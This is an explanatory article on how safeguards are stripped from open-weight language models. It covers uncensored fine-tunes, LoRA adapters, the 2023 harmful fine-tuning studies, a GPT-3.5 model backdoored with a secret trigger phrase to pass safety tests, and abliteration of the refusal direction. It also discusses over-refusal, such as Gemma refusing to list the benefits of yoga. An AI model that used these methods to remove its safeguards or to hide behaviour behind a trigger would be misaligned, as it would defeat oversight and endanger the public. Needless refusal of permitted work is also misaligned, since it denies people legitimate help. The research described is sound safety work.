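# Removing refusals from open-weight AI models: uncensored fine-tunes, refusal-direction edits and add-on adapters

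## Open weights, trained refusals and add-on components

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually train such models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. But the refusal behavior is stored in the downloadable parameters, so anyone who has them can remove it. That person can then share the result, either as an altered copy of the whole model or as a small add-on file that others attach to the original. The term "refusal-removed model" covers both forms, whatever method produced them. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

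### What a developer publishes, and what it gives up

A model's parameters are commonly called its weights. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, multiplies those lists by large grids of numbers (matrices) in one layer after another, and ends with a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The weights are mostly the entries of those matrices, and training sets their values. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review. The finished weights are nonetheless stored as an ordinary file. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger model and a file of about 65 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's disk.

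Most open-weight releases that people call "open source" are not, because the developer withholds the training data and training code. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that the weights matter most for governance, because a person needs them to repurpose a model. Licenses that forbid certain uses are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's license prohibited.

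Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can inspect the model, speakers of neglected languages can adapt it, and users with sensitive data can keep that data on their own machines. But the developer gives up control after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model available only through the company's own service. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million monthly downloads when they wrote and which OpenAI cannot withdraw. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users but not anyone who has already saved one. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The developer also can't see who is using the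 model or for what.

This matters more as open models get stronger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the lag at only several months.

### Refusal training and the safeguards around it

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on trillions of word fragments, and it picks up language, facts and skills. In post-training, developers teach it to behave as an assistant. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, happens mainly in post-training. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely.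 For example, if raters prefer a refusal when a user asks how to make a poison, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Researchers usually measure the result by the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, or by the compliance rate, the share it answers.

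A company that serves a model over the internet can add further safeguards. It can use classifiers, which are separate AI systems, to screen what users send and what the model returns. It can also check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and ban accounts.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows how much can depend on this outer layer. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone may use it, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it explained that if a classifier detects a request about, for example, hacking, a less capable model answers instead of Fable. Anthropic also ran hacking tests in which the classifiers blocked such requests outright. Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks, although nobody in those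 tests was trying to get around the classifiers. It had the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

A person who runs an open-weight model privately decides what software surrounds it, and can leave out that outer layer, including any classifiers the developer supplies. There is no account to ban and no company log to read. Of the measures that govern what a model will do with its knowledge, only safety training still applies after release. Data filtering, which leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, also survives release, but it limits what the model knows. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organization Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that safety training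 is the only mitigation that still applies after release. This is a little too strong, since the framework itself names data filtering as an exception.

Refusals can also fail without any change to the weights. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer something it would normally refuse, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play or a cipher. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaking from altering the weights. A jailbreak takes some skill to write and a provider may patch it, whereas an altered model needs no special wording, stays altered, and circulates freely in copies. Tampering is a broader term for any change to a released model's weights, or to its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), that weakens its safeguards.

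### Willingness and ability

A model's refusal rate does not measure its hazardous capability, meaning knowledge or skill that could materially help someone cause serious harm. A strong model may refuse every dangerous request and still have the relevant knowledge. A weak model that complies with every request poses little danger if its instructions, however fluent, would never work.

Refusal training mainly affects whether a model answers a request, rather than what knowledge it has. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge earlier, in pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change afterwards. Refusal training also only rewards the model for declining a certain kind of request, which it can do without losing any knowledge. Developers have a reason to keep the knowledge, too, because vaccine researchers and security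 engineers ask legitimate questions that draw on the same biology and code. Unlearning methods do target the knowledge itself, but Tse and colleagues report that these have obscured hazardous knowledge rather than deleted it.

Tampering can still make a model more or less capable. Careless editing may damage its general competence, although Sokhansanj reports from earlier studies that the loss on ordinary tasks is usually small. Training on expert material may add skills the original lacked. Counting refusals before and after a change is therefore a poor way to judge how dangerous a model is. That requires a worst-case test, which evaluates what the model can do once its refusals are gone. Tse and colleagues define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them, and they cite evidence that the gap widens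 as models get larger.

### Fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Most of it is harmless, such as adapting a model for legal drafting, medical notes or a minority language. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it produces a new file as large as the old one. GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, takes up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred fully fine-tuned versions would take up 35 terabytes (Hu, Shen and colleagues, *LoRA*, 2021).

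Their alternative was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, now a standard kind of adapter. An adapter is a small file of extra parameters that changes a model's behavior when someone attaches it. Take a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns. Full fine-tuning in effect adds a correction of the same size, with *d* × *d* entries of its own. LoRA leaves *W* frozen and writes the correction as the product of two thin matrices: *B*, with *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A*, with *r* rows and *d* columns. If *x* is the input to the matrix, the output changes from *Wx* to

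*Wx* + *BAx*.

Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, which together have far fewer entries than the original matrix because the rank, *r*, is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-16 adapter for it has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries in each of *A* and *B*, or 131,072 in total, about 0.8% of the original. For a *d* by *d* matrix the fraction is 2*r*/*d*, so at a given rank it falls as the matrix grows.

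An adapter can also leave many matrices unchanged, which shrinks the file further. In one GPT-3 example, Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices in each of 96 layers, at rank 4. With *d* equal to 12,288, the adapter contains about 19 million numbers. This reduced the file stored for each new version from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the size.

An adapter does nothing without the model it modifies. A user can swap one adapter for another or permanently add *BA* to *W*. The resulting matrix runs at the same speed as the original and has the same dimensions, so its shape does not show that it was changed. Later designs such as *BaLoRA* (2026) still start with a frozen matrix and two thin ones, then merge them.

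A merge is a model made by combining the parameters of several models or adapters. The simplest kind folds an adapter into its base model. Another common kind averages, entry by entry, the weights of two models derived from the same original, in the hope of combining their strengths. The merged model can also lack refusals if one of its source models does. Sokhansanj describes people merging models that lack safeguards with other models to make more powerful ones.

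Quantization stores each weight with less precision. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each, and a quantized copy rounds them to 8 bits, 4 bits or fewer. At 16 bits, gpt-oss-120b would take up about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stores over 90% of the model's weights at 4.25 bits, so it fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes. Rounding usually reduces accuracy only slightly. It can also affect safeguards, and Casper and colleagues list it, along with merging, among the changes known to impair a model's safety. A quantized copy that someone makes after release is, strictly, not the model that the developer tested.

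The largest open-weight models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to come mostly from well-resourced groups. However, they note that once one capable team has stripped the safeguards, people with far fewer resources can download the result.

### Why a small file can change so much

An adapter can transform a model's behavior by adding less than 1% more numbers. This is partly because the correction applies to every piece of text that passes through the matrix, and adapters usually sit in many layers at once.

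The correction is also concentrated. A layer's activations are a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to features of the text or of the answer being prepared. A rank-*r* adapter can act along at most *r* directions, but it can act on those very strongly. For one matrix in GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured a rank-4 correction with a magnitude of 6.91, about a ninth of the original matrix's 61.95. Along the directions where the correction acted, the original had a magnitude of only 0.32, so the adapter amplified them more than twentyfold. They inferred that an adapter may work by amplifying features that the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasize.

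For some tasks, rank-1 adapters, which change each adapted matrix along a single direction, were enough. On a test of turning plain questions into database queries, GPT-3 scored 73.4% with rank-1 adapters and 73.5% with rank-64 ones, a difference well within the noise. Hu and colleagues did not expect such small adapters to work for every task, and suggested that a task in a language the model had never learned might well require retraining the whole model.

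Those experiments were not about safety, and they covered only one model and a few tasks, but they suggest why refusals are easy to remove. A model trained to refuse can already both answer and decline, so making it refuse less requires no new knowledge. More direct evidence came in 2024, when researchers identified a "refusal direction", a single direction in a model's activations whose strength largely determines whether it refuses.

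### The system that a test examines

Any safety test examines a particular combination of weights, numerical precision, adapters (if any), filters and company monitoring. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card, rather than a system card, because other people would build the systems in which the models run. Tse and colleagues ask developers to re-test the affected components after any material change to a model's training, architecture, tools or mode of release, but many changes to open-weight models happen on machines that the developer never sees. A high refusal rate may be accurate for the released file yet give almost no information about the same file with an adapter attached. A finding that the model lacks some piece of knowledge might hold up better.

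## 2023: uncensored fine-tunes and the first warnings

Hobbyists made the first popular models without refusals. In early 2023 Meta released a language model called LLaMA to researchers, and copies quickly leaked. LLaMA was a base model, which means it had been pretrained but not post-trained. Volunteers added instruction tuning by training it further on thousands of instructions paired with suitable answers, which they typically got from ChatGPT. ChatGPT declined some of the requests, so the new models also learned when to decline and how to word a refusal.

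Eric Hartford, a programmer whom Microsoft had laid off the year before, found ChatGPT's refusals frustrating. In May 2023 he published an uncensored fine-tune, a model trained further on examples chosen to contain no refusals. He started from a base model, which had never had refusal training, so he didn't have to remove refusals from a finished model. This was easier than undoing refusals that a developer had deliberately trained in.

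Other chatbots of this kind appeared within months. *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (Thompson, 2023), a New York Times article, described several, many of them made for little or no money. Hartford's model still declined some of the newspaper's requests, including one about building a bomb. But it offered several ways of harming people and gave detailed instructions for using drugs, while ChatGPT refused similar requests.

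### Hartford's argument and its critics

Hartford made the case for such models in an essay, *Uncensored Models*. He objected to refusals in models that people run themselves, but thought it right for a public chatbot to resist explaining how to make bombs.

Hartford argued that refusals often block legitimate work. A novelist may need to write a murderer who behaves like one, and a curious person may want to know how a bomb works without wanting to build one. He quoted an example from one open model's training data in which the user sets a word puzzle that involves hiding a short message in a list of quotations about success. The answer in the data is a refusal, on the grounds that espionage is illegal.

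He also argued that "every demographic and interest group deserves their model." Models trained on ChatGPT's answers inherited OpenAI's choices about what to refuse, which he thought reflected American popular culture, American law and progressive politics. People in other countries and Americans who disagreed with those choices had no say in them.

Hartford also argued from ownership. A knife or a car does what its owner wants, and he saw no reason why software on his own computer should refuse his requests. He held the user responsible for the consequences. He still saw a place for safeguards, and wanted "composable alignment", in which people start from a model with no built-in restrictions and add the ones they choose. A school and a crime writer could then start with the same model and restrict it differently.

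Over-refusal was a real problem for others besides Hartford. The volunteers behind Open Assistant, a chatbot that 13,500 people helped to build, told Thompson that their first safety system had blocked legitimate questions. But over-refusal is a reason to build a model that makes fewer mistakes about what to refuse, not necessarily one that refuses nothing, since a novelist can write about a poisoner without a working recipe.

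A reader commenting on Hartford's essay pointed out a different weakness in the argument about values. Hartford had tried to remove "biased" answers as well as refusals, so he had replaced OpenAI's judgment with his own. The results did not look neutral either. For *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*, an article about a venture capital firm's support for his work, reporters at 404 Media asked two of his models why some races had lower IQs than others. One answered that there was "some evidence" for the idea, and the other that no valid evidence supported it.

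The comparison with a knife works best when the harm is limited and the police can find the culprit. It works badly for a pandemic, because the victims never agreed to the risk and no culprit could compensate them. Yannic Kilcher, a co-founder of Open Assistant, gave Thompson a better defense when he argued that fake news does its damage when people distribute it, so the platforms that carry it should deal with it. That is a fair point about propaganda, but instructions for a weapon can do harm even if only one person reads them.

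Hartford took the objections seriously enough to ask GPT-4 for a rebuttal and publish it. The rebuttal stressed the risk of misuse. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford granted that "both sides have validity" but held that his own argument was stronger. He also told Thompson that nobody could stop uncensored models from spreading. This forecast was about right, since by 2025 Sokhansanj could study more than 8,600 repositories whose labels suggested weakened safeguards.

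### Undoing refusal training

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, whose chat versions were a harder target than the hobbyists' models because Meta had given them extensive safety training. In October three research teams reported that a little further training undid most of it.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested the smallest Llama 2 chat model, which has 7 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. They collected 330 harmful test requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibited, and kept them separate from the harmful examples used in training. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers graded 5, the most harmful grade, so it is stricter than a compliance rate, which can include weak or partial answers.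 The table gives the rate before and after each kind of further training.

| Further training | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| 10 examples with no explicitly harmful content (worst result) | 0% → 72.1% | 0% → 87.3% |
| Two widely used harmless datasets | 0.3–0.6% → 12.1–16.1% | 4.5–5.5% → 23.9–31.8% |

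Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 at OpenAI's prices, whereas developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training. Qi and colleagues inferred from this imbalance that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

The bottom row of the table covers fine-tuning by people who mean no harm. Training on ordinary, harmless instructions made both models more likely to answer dangerous requests. Qi and colleagues suggested that a model may forget its earlier safety training as it learns new material, or that training that rewards only helpfulness may make it less cautious. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where safety declined most. A company that adapts a model for customer service and tests only how well it serves customers would miss these changes.

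Testing a fine-tuned model for safety helps, but a malicious developer can train the model to pass. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of their test requests, not far from the original's 1.8%. When they added a secret phrase to the same requests, the rate rose to 63.3%.

*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied eight models from five organizations. After an hour of training on a graphics processor with 100 examples, the models produced harmful content but still answered ordinary questions well.

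In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, using an adapter and less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the altered one refused 5 (0.6%). The altered model also rarely refused requests about copyright, a subject absent from the training data. Its score on a broad test of knowledge did not fall (62% before, 63% after). On a separate set of requests, the unaltered Llama 2 models still refused 35 to 55% of the time when given a simple jailbreak.

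Lermen and colleagues kept their model, data and exact methods private. They urged developers to test what fine-tuning can do to a model before releasing its weights. Meta's paper on Llama 2 did not discuss the risk from fine-tuning.

All three teams mainly measured whether models would answer. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases and, for the largest model, also had a person read the responses. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade how far each answer broke the rules. Neither method can show that a set of instructions would work.

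### What later research changed

The central finding still held in 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute reported that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to remove safeguards (cited in Gomes, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). Gomes stresses that Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of a closed model too, so keeping the weights secret does not protect a model if the company sells fine-tuning.

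A company that keeps its model's weights private can, for instance, inspect customers' training data or mix in examples of refusals. Once the weights are public, it can't impose these safeguards on someone training a private copy. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%, though still far above the original 1.8%.

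*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), a study of models that take images as well as text, qualified the finding about harmless data. It found harmful samples in a popular training set, and models retrained without them recovered only part of the lost safety. Some of the damage attributed to harmless data may therefore come from unnoticed harmful examples, and some from fine-tuning itself. Models trained with adapters were less safe than fully fine-tuned ones before the harmful samples were removed but about as safe afterwards, so adapters seem to be especially sensitive to a small amount of bad data.

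Accidental damage is also largely avoidable. *Safe LoRA* (2024) describes a correction to adapters that preserves a model's refusals. In one comparison, the corrected model was very slightly safer than the original, even though it was trained on harmful data. On a harmless task, summarizing dialogues, a corrected model scored about 49%, compared with roughly 50% for ordinary fine-tuning. But the correction is optional, so it helps careful companies but doesn't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals.

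### The pandemic exercise

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) examined whether a model without refusals would answer dangerous questions and how much its answers would help. The researchers, from MIT and biosecurity organizations including SecureBio, recruited 17 people, ranging from complete beginners in biology to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each played a bioterrorist trying to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The researchers chose that virus partly because people today have considerable immunity to its relatives, which makes it unlikely to cause another pandemic.

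Participants questioned two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2: Meta's ordinary chat model and a version without refusals, which the team had also trained on virology papers. They could search the web as well. The researchers told them to make their malicious purpose obvious because the ordinary model refused requests that were blatant enough, so it could stand in for a future model with perfect safeguards, which would refuse them too.

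The original model refused nearly all of the requests, while the altered model almost always tried to answer, often after a remark about ethics. No participant assembled a complete plan in the one to three hours they had, though one came very close. All but one found the altered model much more helpful than the original. In the researchers' own tests, the altered model could guide a user along an entire route in 30 minutes if the user could recognize its mistakes. The original model had the same knowledge, but extracting it took a laborious jailbreak.

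Gopal and colleagues concluded that if developers release the weights of more capable models in future, people will get this kind of help from those models, however good the original safeguards are. They estimated that training Llama 2 70B cost $3–6 million, while a hobbyist had removed its refusals for about $200. They proposed making developers who release weights liable for catastrophes above a set size and requiring them to insure against that liability.

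The study had no group that worked without a language model. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued that this left open whether the model added to the danger. To show that it did, researchers would need evidence that people could not easily get the same information elsewhere, and that lack of information is what holds would-be attackers back. The researchers had drawn up their own checklist of necessary facts from public sources, so experts could find the material without Llama 2. Nobody had measured how far beginners would get with a search engine.

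Comparing the two models can't fill this gap, because every participant used both models and the web. The results show which model answered more readily, but not how much either one contributed.

1a3orn also objected to a change in the paper's second version, dated November 1, 2023. Critics had complained that any dangerous knowledge might have come from the virology papers in the training data. The new version stated that training on those papers had not appreciably improved the model, but it reported no experiment to support this.

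Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They wrote that they were claiming models make information easier to understand and use, not that the information is otherwise unattainable. 1a3orn replied that one could have said the same of search engines. In the discussion below *Propaganda or Science*, one of the study's authors acknowledged "some justified criticisms". The team had considered a search-only group and decided against it. The author agreed that the study did not show that existing open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts, but stood by the warning about future ones. On this view, a good model is more like a cheap expert who can explain why an experiment failed than like a library.

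Jeff Kaufman, who worked with some of the authors at SecureBio, wrote in *Public Weights?* (2023) that the paper had shown pretty well that public weights make safeguards easy to remove. He thought it left open whether the models of the day were already useful for causing a pandemic, and he wanted a follow-up with a control group. He guessed that people without a language model would do quite a bit worse, but a prediction market put the chance of that at only 17%.

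By the end of 2023, few people doubted that anyone with the weights could remove a model's refusals. Most people in the debate also thought that open models knew too little for this to matter much yet. Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which open release does more harm than good. In a 2023 post that 1a3orn quotes, Anthropic judged that models without safeguards could already help someone misuse biology more than the internet alone could. It called the effect "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and warned that the risk could become real within two to three years.

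## 2024: the refusal direction, and what removing it changes

The fine-tuning experiments of 2023 showed that refusals are easy to remove, but not how a model represents them. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so it is hard to tell which changes mattered. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that refusal in many chat models depends largely on one feature of the activations, which they called the refusal direction. Their result helps explain why refusals are so fragile, and it gave people a simpler way to remove them.

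### Activations and directions

A model's activations can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think that concepts such as sentiment, topic or truth correspond to directions in that space. The more strongly a concept is present, the further the arrow extends along that concept's direction.

Two dimensions are enough to show how the measurement works. Suppose the activations are (4, 3) and the direction of interest is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. To find the component of the activations along that direction, multiply the matching entries and add the results:

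4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8.

The arrow (4, 3) has length 5 and a component of 4.8 along the direction, so nearly all of it points that way. Dividing 4.8 by 5 gives 0.96, the cosine similarity of the two arrows. Cosine similarity is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The arrow (−4, 3) is just as long, but its component is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, so it contains none of the feature. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles, so a cosine similarity of 0.5 means a substantial overlap.

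Researchers can also change a component while a model is running. If a direction controls a behavior, strengthening it should produce the behavior and suppressing it should stop the behavior.

### The evidence from 13 models

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models of 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters from five families, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. They compared each model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and found a direction that distinguished the two.

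They then suppressed that direction and gave the models 100 harmful requests. The unaltered models had refused nearly all of them. Suppressing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe content. The researchers scored each answer twice, by searching for stock refusal phrases and by running a classifier that detects harmful content, because a model can avoid saying "I'm sorry" and still write nothing harmful.

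Strengthening the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to give three physical benefits of yoga, responding that yoga can be dangerous and should not be attempted without guidance.

The two experiments are convincing only in combination. Suppressing the direction might have stopped refusals by damaging the model, but damage would be unlikely to produce the fluent safety warning about yoga that appeared when the direction was strengthened. Strengthening it might have triggered refusals by a route that the model never normally uses, but suppressing an unused route would not have made the model comply.

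Arditi and colleagues also studied a jailbreak that adds a string of seemingly meaningless text to a harmful request. In the smallest Qwen model, the string reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The result covers one jailbreak string and one model, but it suggests that some jailbreaks and some kinds of tampering exploit the same weakness.

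Someone who has the weights can edit them so that the model can no longer express the direction, a permanent change known as abliteration. This is mathematically equivalent to suppressing the direction while the model runs, so the results for one also hold for the other. Arditi and colleagues estimated that altering a model with 70 billion parameters took less than $5 of computing, whereas Lermen and colleagues had needed a budget of up to $200 for fine-tuning. The method also required no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that it made removing refusals slightly easier, but argued that it did not substantially change the risk of publishing weights, since fine-tuning could already remove refusals.

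The edit did not remove every refusal. On another set of 159 harmful requests, a classifier judged that the edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78 to 84%. The edited Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to only 4 to 23% when Meta's default safety instructions came before each request, and to 61 to 80% without those instructions, which a private user can leave out. The edited Llama models could evidently still refuse, so the direction was only part of their refusal mechanism.

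Arditi and colleagues described their paper as closer to an "existence proof" than a study of the best way to find a refusal direction. They named the direction for its effect, but said it might represent something like harm or danger.

### One direction or several

The word "single" in the paper's title could mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, or that a model has only one such direction. Later research mostly supports the first claim, at least for refusals on safety grounds, and contradicts the second.

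Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions that would pass the same two-sided test. They found whole regions of them, which they called concept cones. If two refusal directions are at right angles and every direction between them also controls refusal, these directions fill a wedge. With more dimensions, the wedge becomes a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Control became less reliable as they added dimensions, especially in the smaller models.

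The directions in a cone might still all act on the same mechanism, even if they are at right angles, because later layers mix the activations. When Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed one direction, a second one at right angles to it also weakened in later layers. They therefore applied a stricter test: suppressing either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged in every layer. Several refusal directions passed, although each new one tended to control refusal less well. In a small Gemma model, suppressing more of these directions together removed more refusals, up to a point. These results are good evidence for more than one mechanism, though the researchers used the same target answers to search for every direction, which may have limited how different the directions could be.

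A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, because the model lacks the necessary ability, or because the user has left out essential information. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the Gemma model they examined most closely, pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles.

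Despite these differences, strengthening any of the 11 directions made the Gemma model refuse at least 92% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and at least 93% of harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. One direction produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced moral objections or reminders that the model was not human. When Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into simpler features, they found a core set shared by many kinds of refusal and others specific to a subject or style.

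The suppression results are harder to interpret. Suppressing a direction based on safety refusals largely stopped those refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. In another test, on requests drawn from all the categories, suppressing the main safety direction reversed only 2 to 14% of refusals, which is surprisingly low if safety refusals had largely disappeared. Suppressing a direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal together reversed 70 to 87%, which supports the idea of a shared core.

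In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in two small models. For safety refusals, one direction gave nearly all the control available, and several different directions worked about equally well. The researchers also studied refusals unrelated to safety by telling a model to refuse everything, including questions such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Even five directions together could not reliably control these refusals. Suppressing those directions left the Llama model refusing and made the Qwen model's text less coherent. The safety direction had little effect on these refusals in either model.

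Many refusal directions in a model give developers less protection than they might seem to, because suppressing one of them can still remove most of the model's safety refusals. But the existence of several directions does suggest that an abliterated model may still decline requests for other reasons, for instance because a question makes no sense.

The studies of several directions covered models with at most 14 billion parameters. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared an earlier and a later release in each of five pairs and found that the newer models were not uniformly more resistant to the edit. Newer models might resist it better if their training spreads refusal more widely or if developers have deliberately trained them to withstand it.

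### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model with its refusal direction removed can probably still tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction. They found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still internally classes the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on that internal classification.

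In a post also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team described how they told the two directions apart. They gave a model a harmless request and asked whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

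A reader of the post objected that answering "No" to a question is not refusing to answer it, and asked whether the refusal direction really controls refusal. The researchers replied that the name describes what the direction does, which seems to be prompting the words models use in refusals. They considered it an open question whether models have any higher-level concept of declining. The objection weakens one half of the test, since pushing a model toward refusal words could itself produce a "No". The other half is stronger, because removing a direction that only triggered refusals would not turn "No" into "Certainly".

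How far the harmfulness and refusal signals separate seems to depend on the model and on where in it researchers look. *HARC* (2026) describes a Llama and a Qwen model in which the two directions overlap closely in the middle layers and separate in the late ones. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found almost no overlap in any layer of a multilingual model between the harm signal and the change in activations that accompanies a refusal. The two papers measured refusal in different ways, so their results do not directly conflict.

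Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined when a model's representation of moral content and its refusal direction form. OLMo 3, an open-weight model, was useful for this because its developer also publishes copies from earlier stages of training. The representation of moral content had largely formed by the end of pretraining. Post-training rotated it by about 40 degrees but otherwise left it unchanged. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, so post-training had mostly created it.

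This fits the view that refusal training adds a fairly thin layer of control to a model that can already interpret its input. That view may not hold for every model. Joad and colleagues cite earlier research that found substantial refusal in base models and suggested that post-training amplifies an existing tendency.

Defenders could use the separation. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that uses a model's own harmfulness signal. On harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, it was 75% accurate with one Qwen model, compared with 17.8% for a dedicated safety classifier. Like other classifiers, it helps only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it.

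### Capabilities after the edit

Arditi and colleagues gave the models standard tests before and after the edit to check for damage. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Science (ARC) | Math (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
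| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Scores on the knowledge, science and math tests differed only slightly, with some higher and some lower. None of these tests measured hazardous capability, but an edit that leaves a model's general knowledge intact probably leaves most of its dangerous knowledge intact too.

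TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that invite common misconceptions, was the exception. Scores fell in every model family, and Yang and colleagues had seen the same thing after fine-tuning in 2023. Arditi and colleagues pointed out that the test covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a safety-trained model might well decline to go along with the question, which would make the drop partly a direct result of removing refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues found larger drops, of 3.0 to 8.3 points, when they suppressed the same kind of refusal direction in seven models.

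Suppressing the refusal direction can also make a model worse at moral judgments. When Reblitz-Richardson suppressed it in a Llama model, accuracy on moral judgments fell from 75% to about 60%. Suppressing random directions left accuracy at about 75%, so the loss was specific to the refusal direction. In OLMo 3, suppressing the refusal direction barely changed accuracy (75% before, 73% after).

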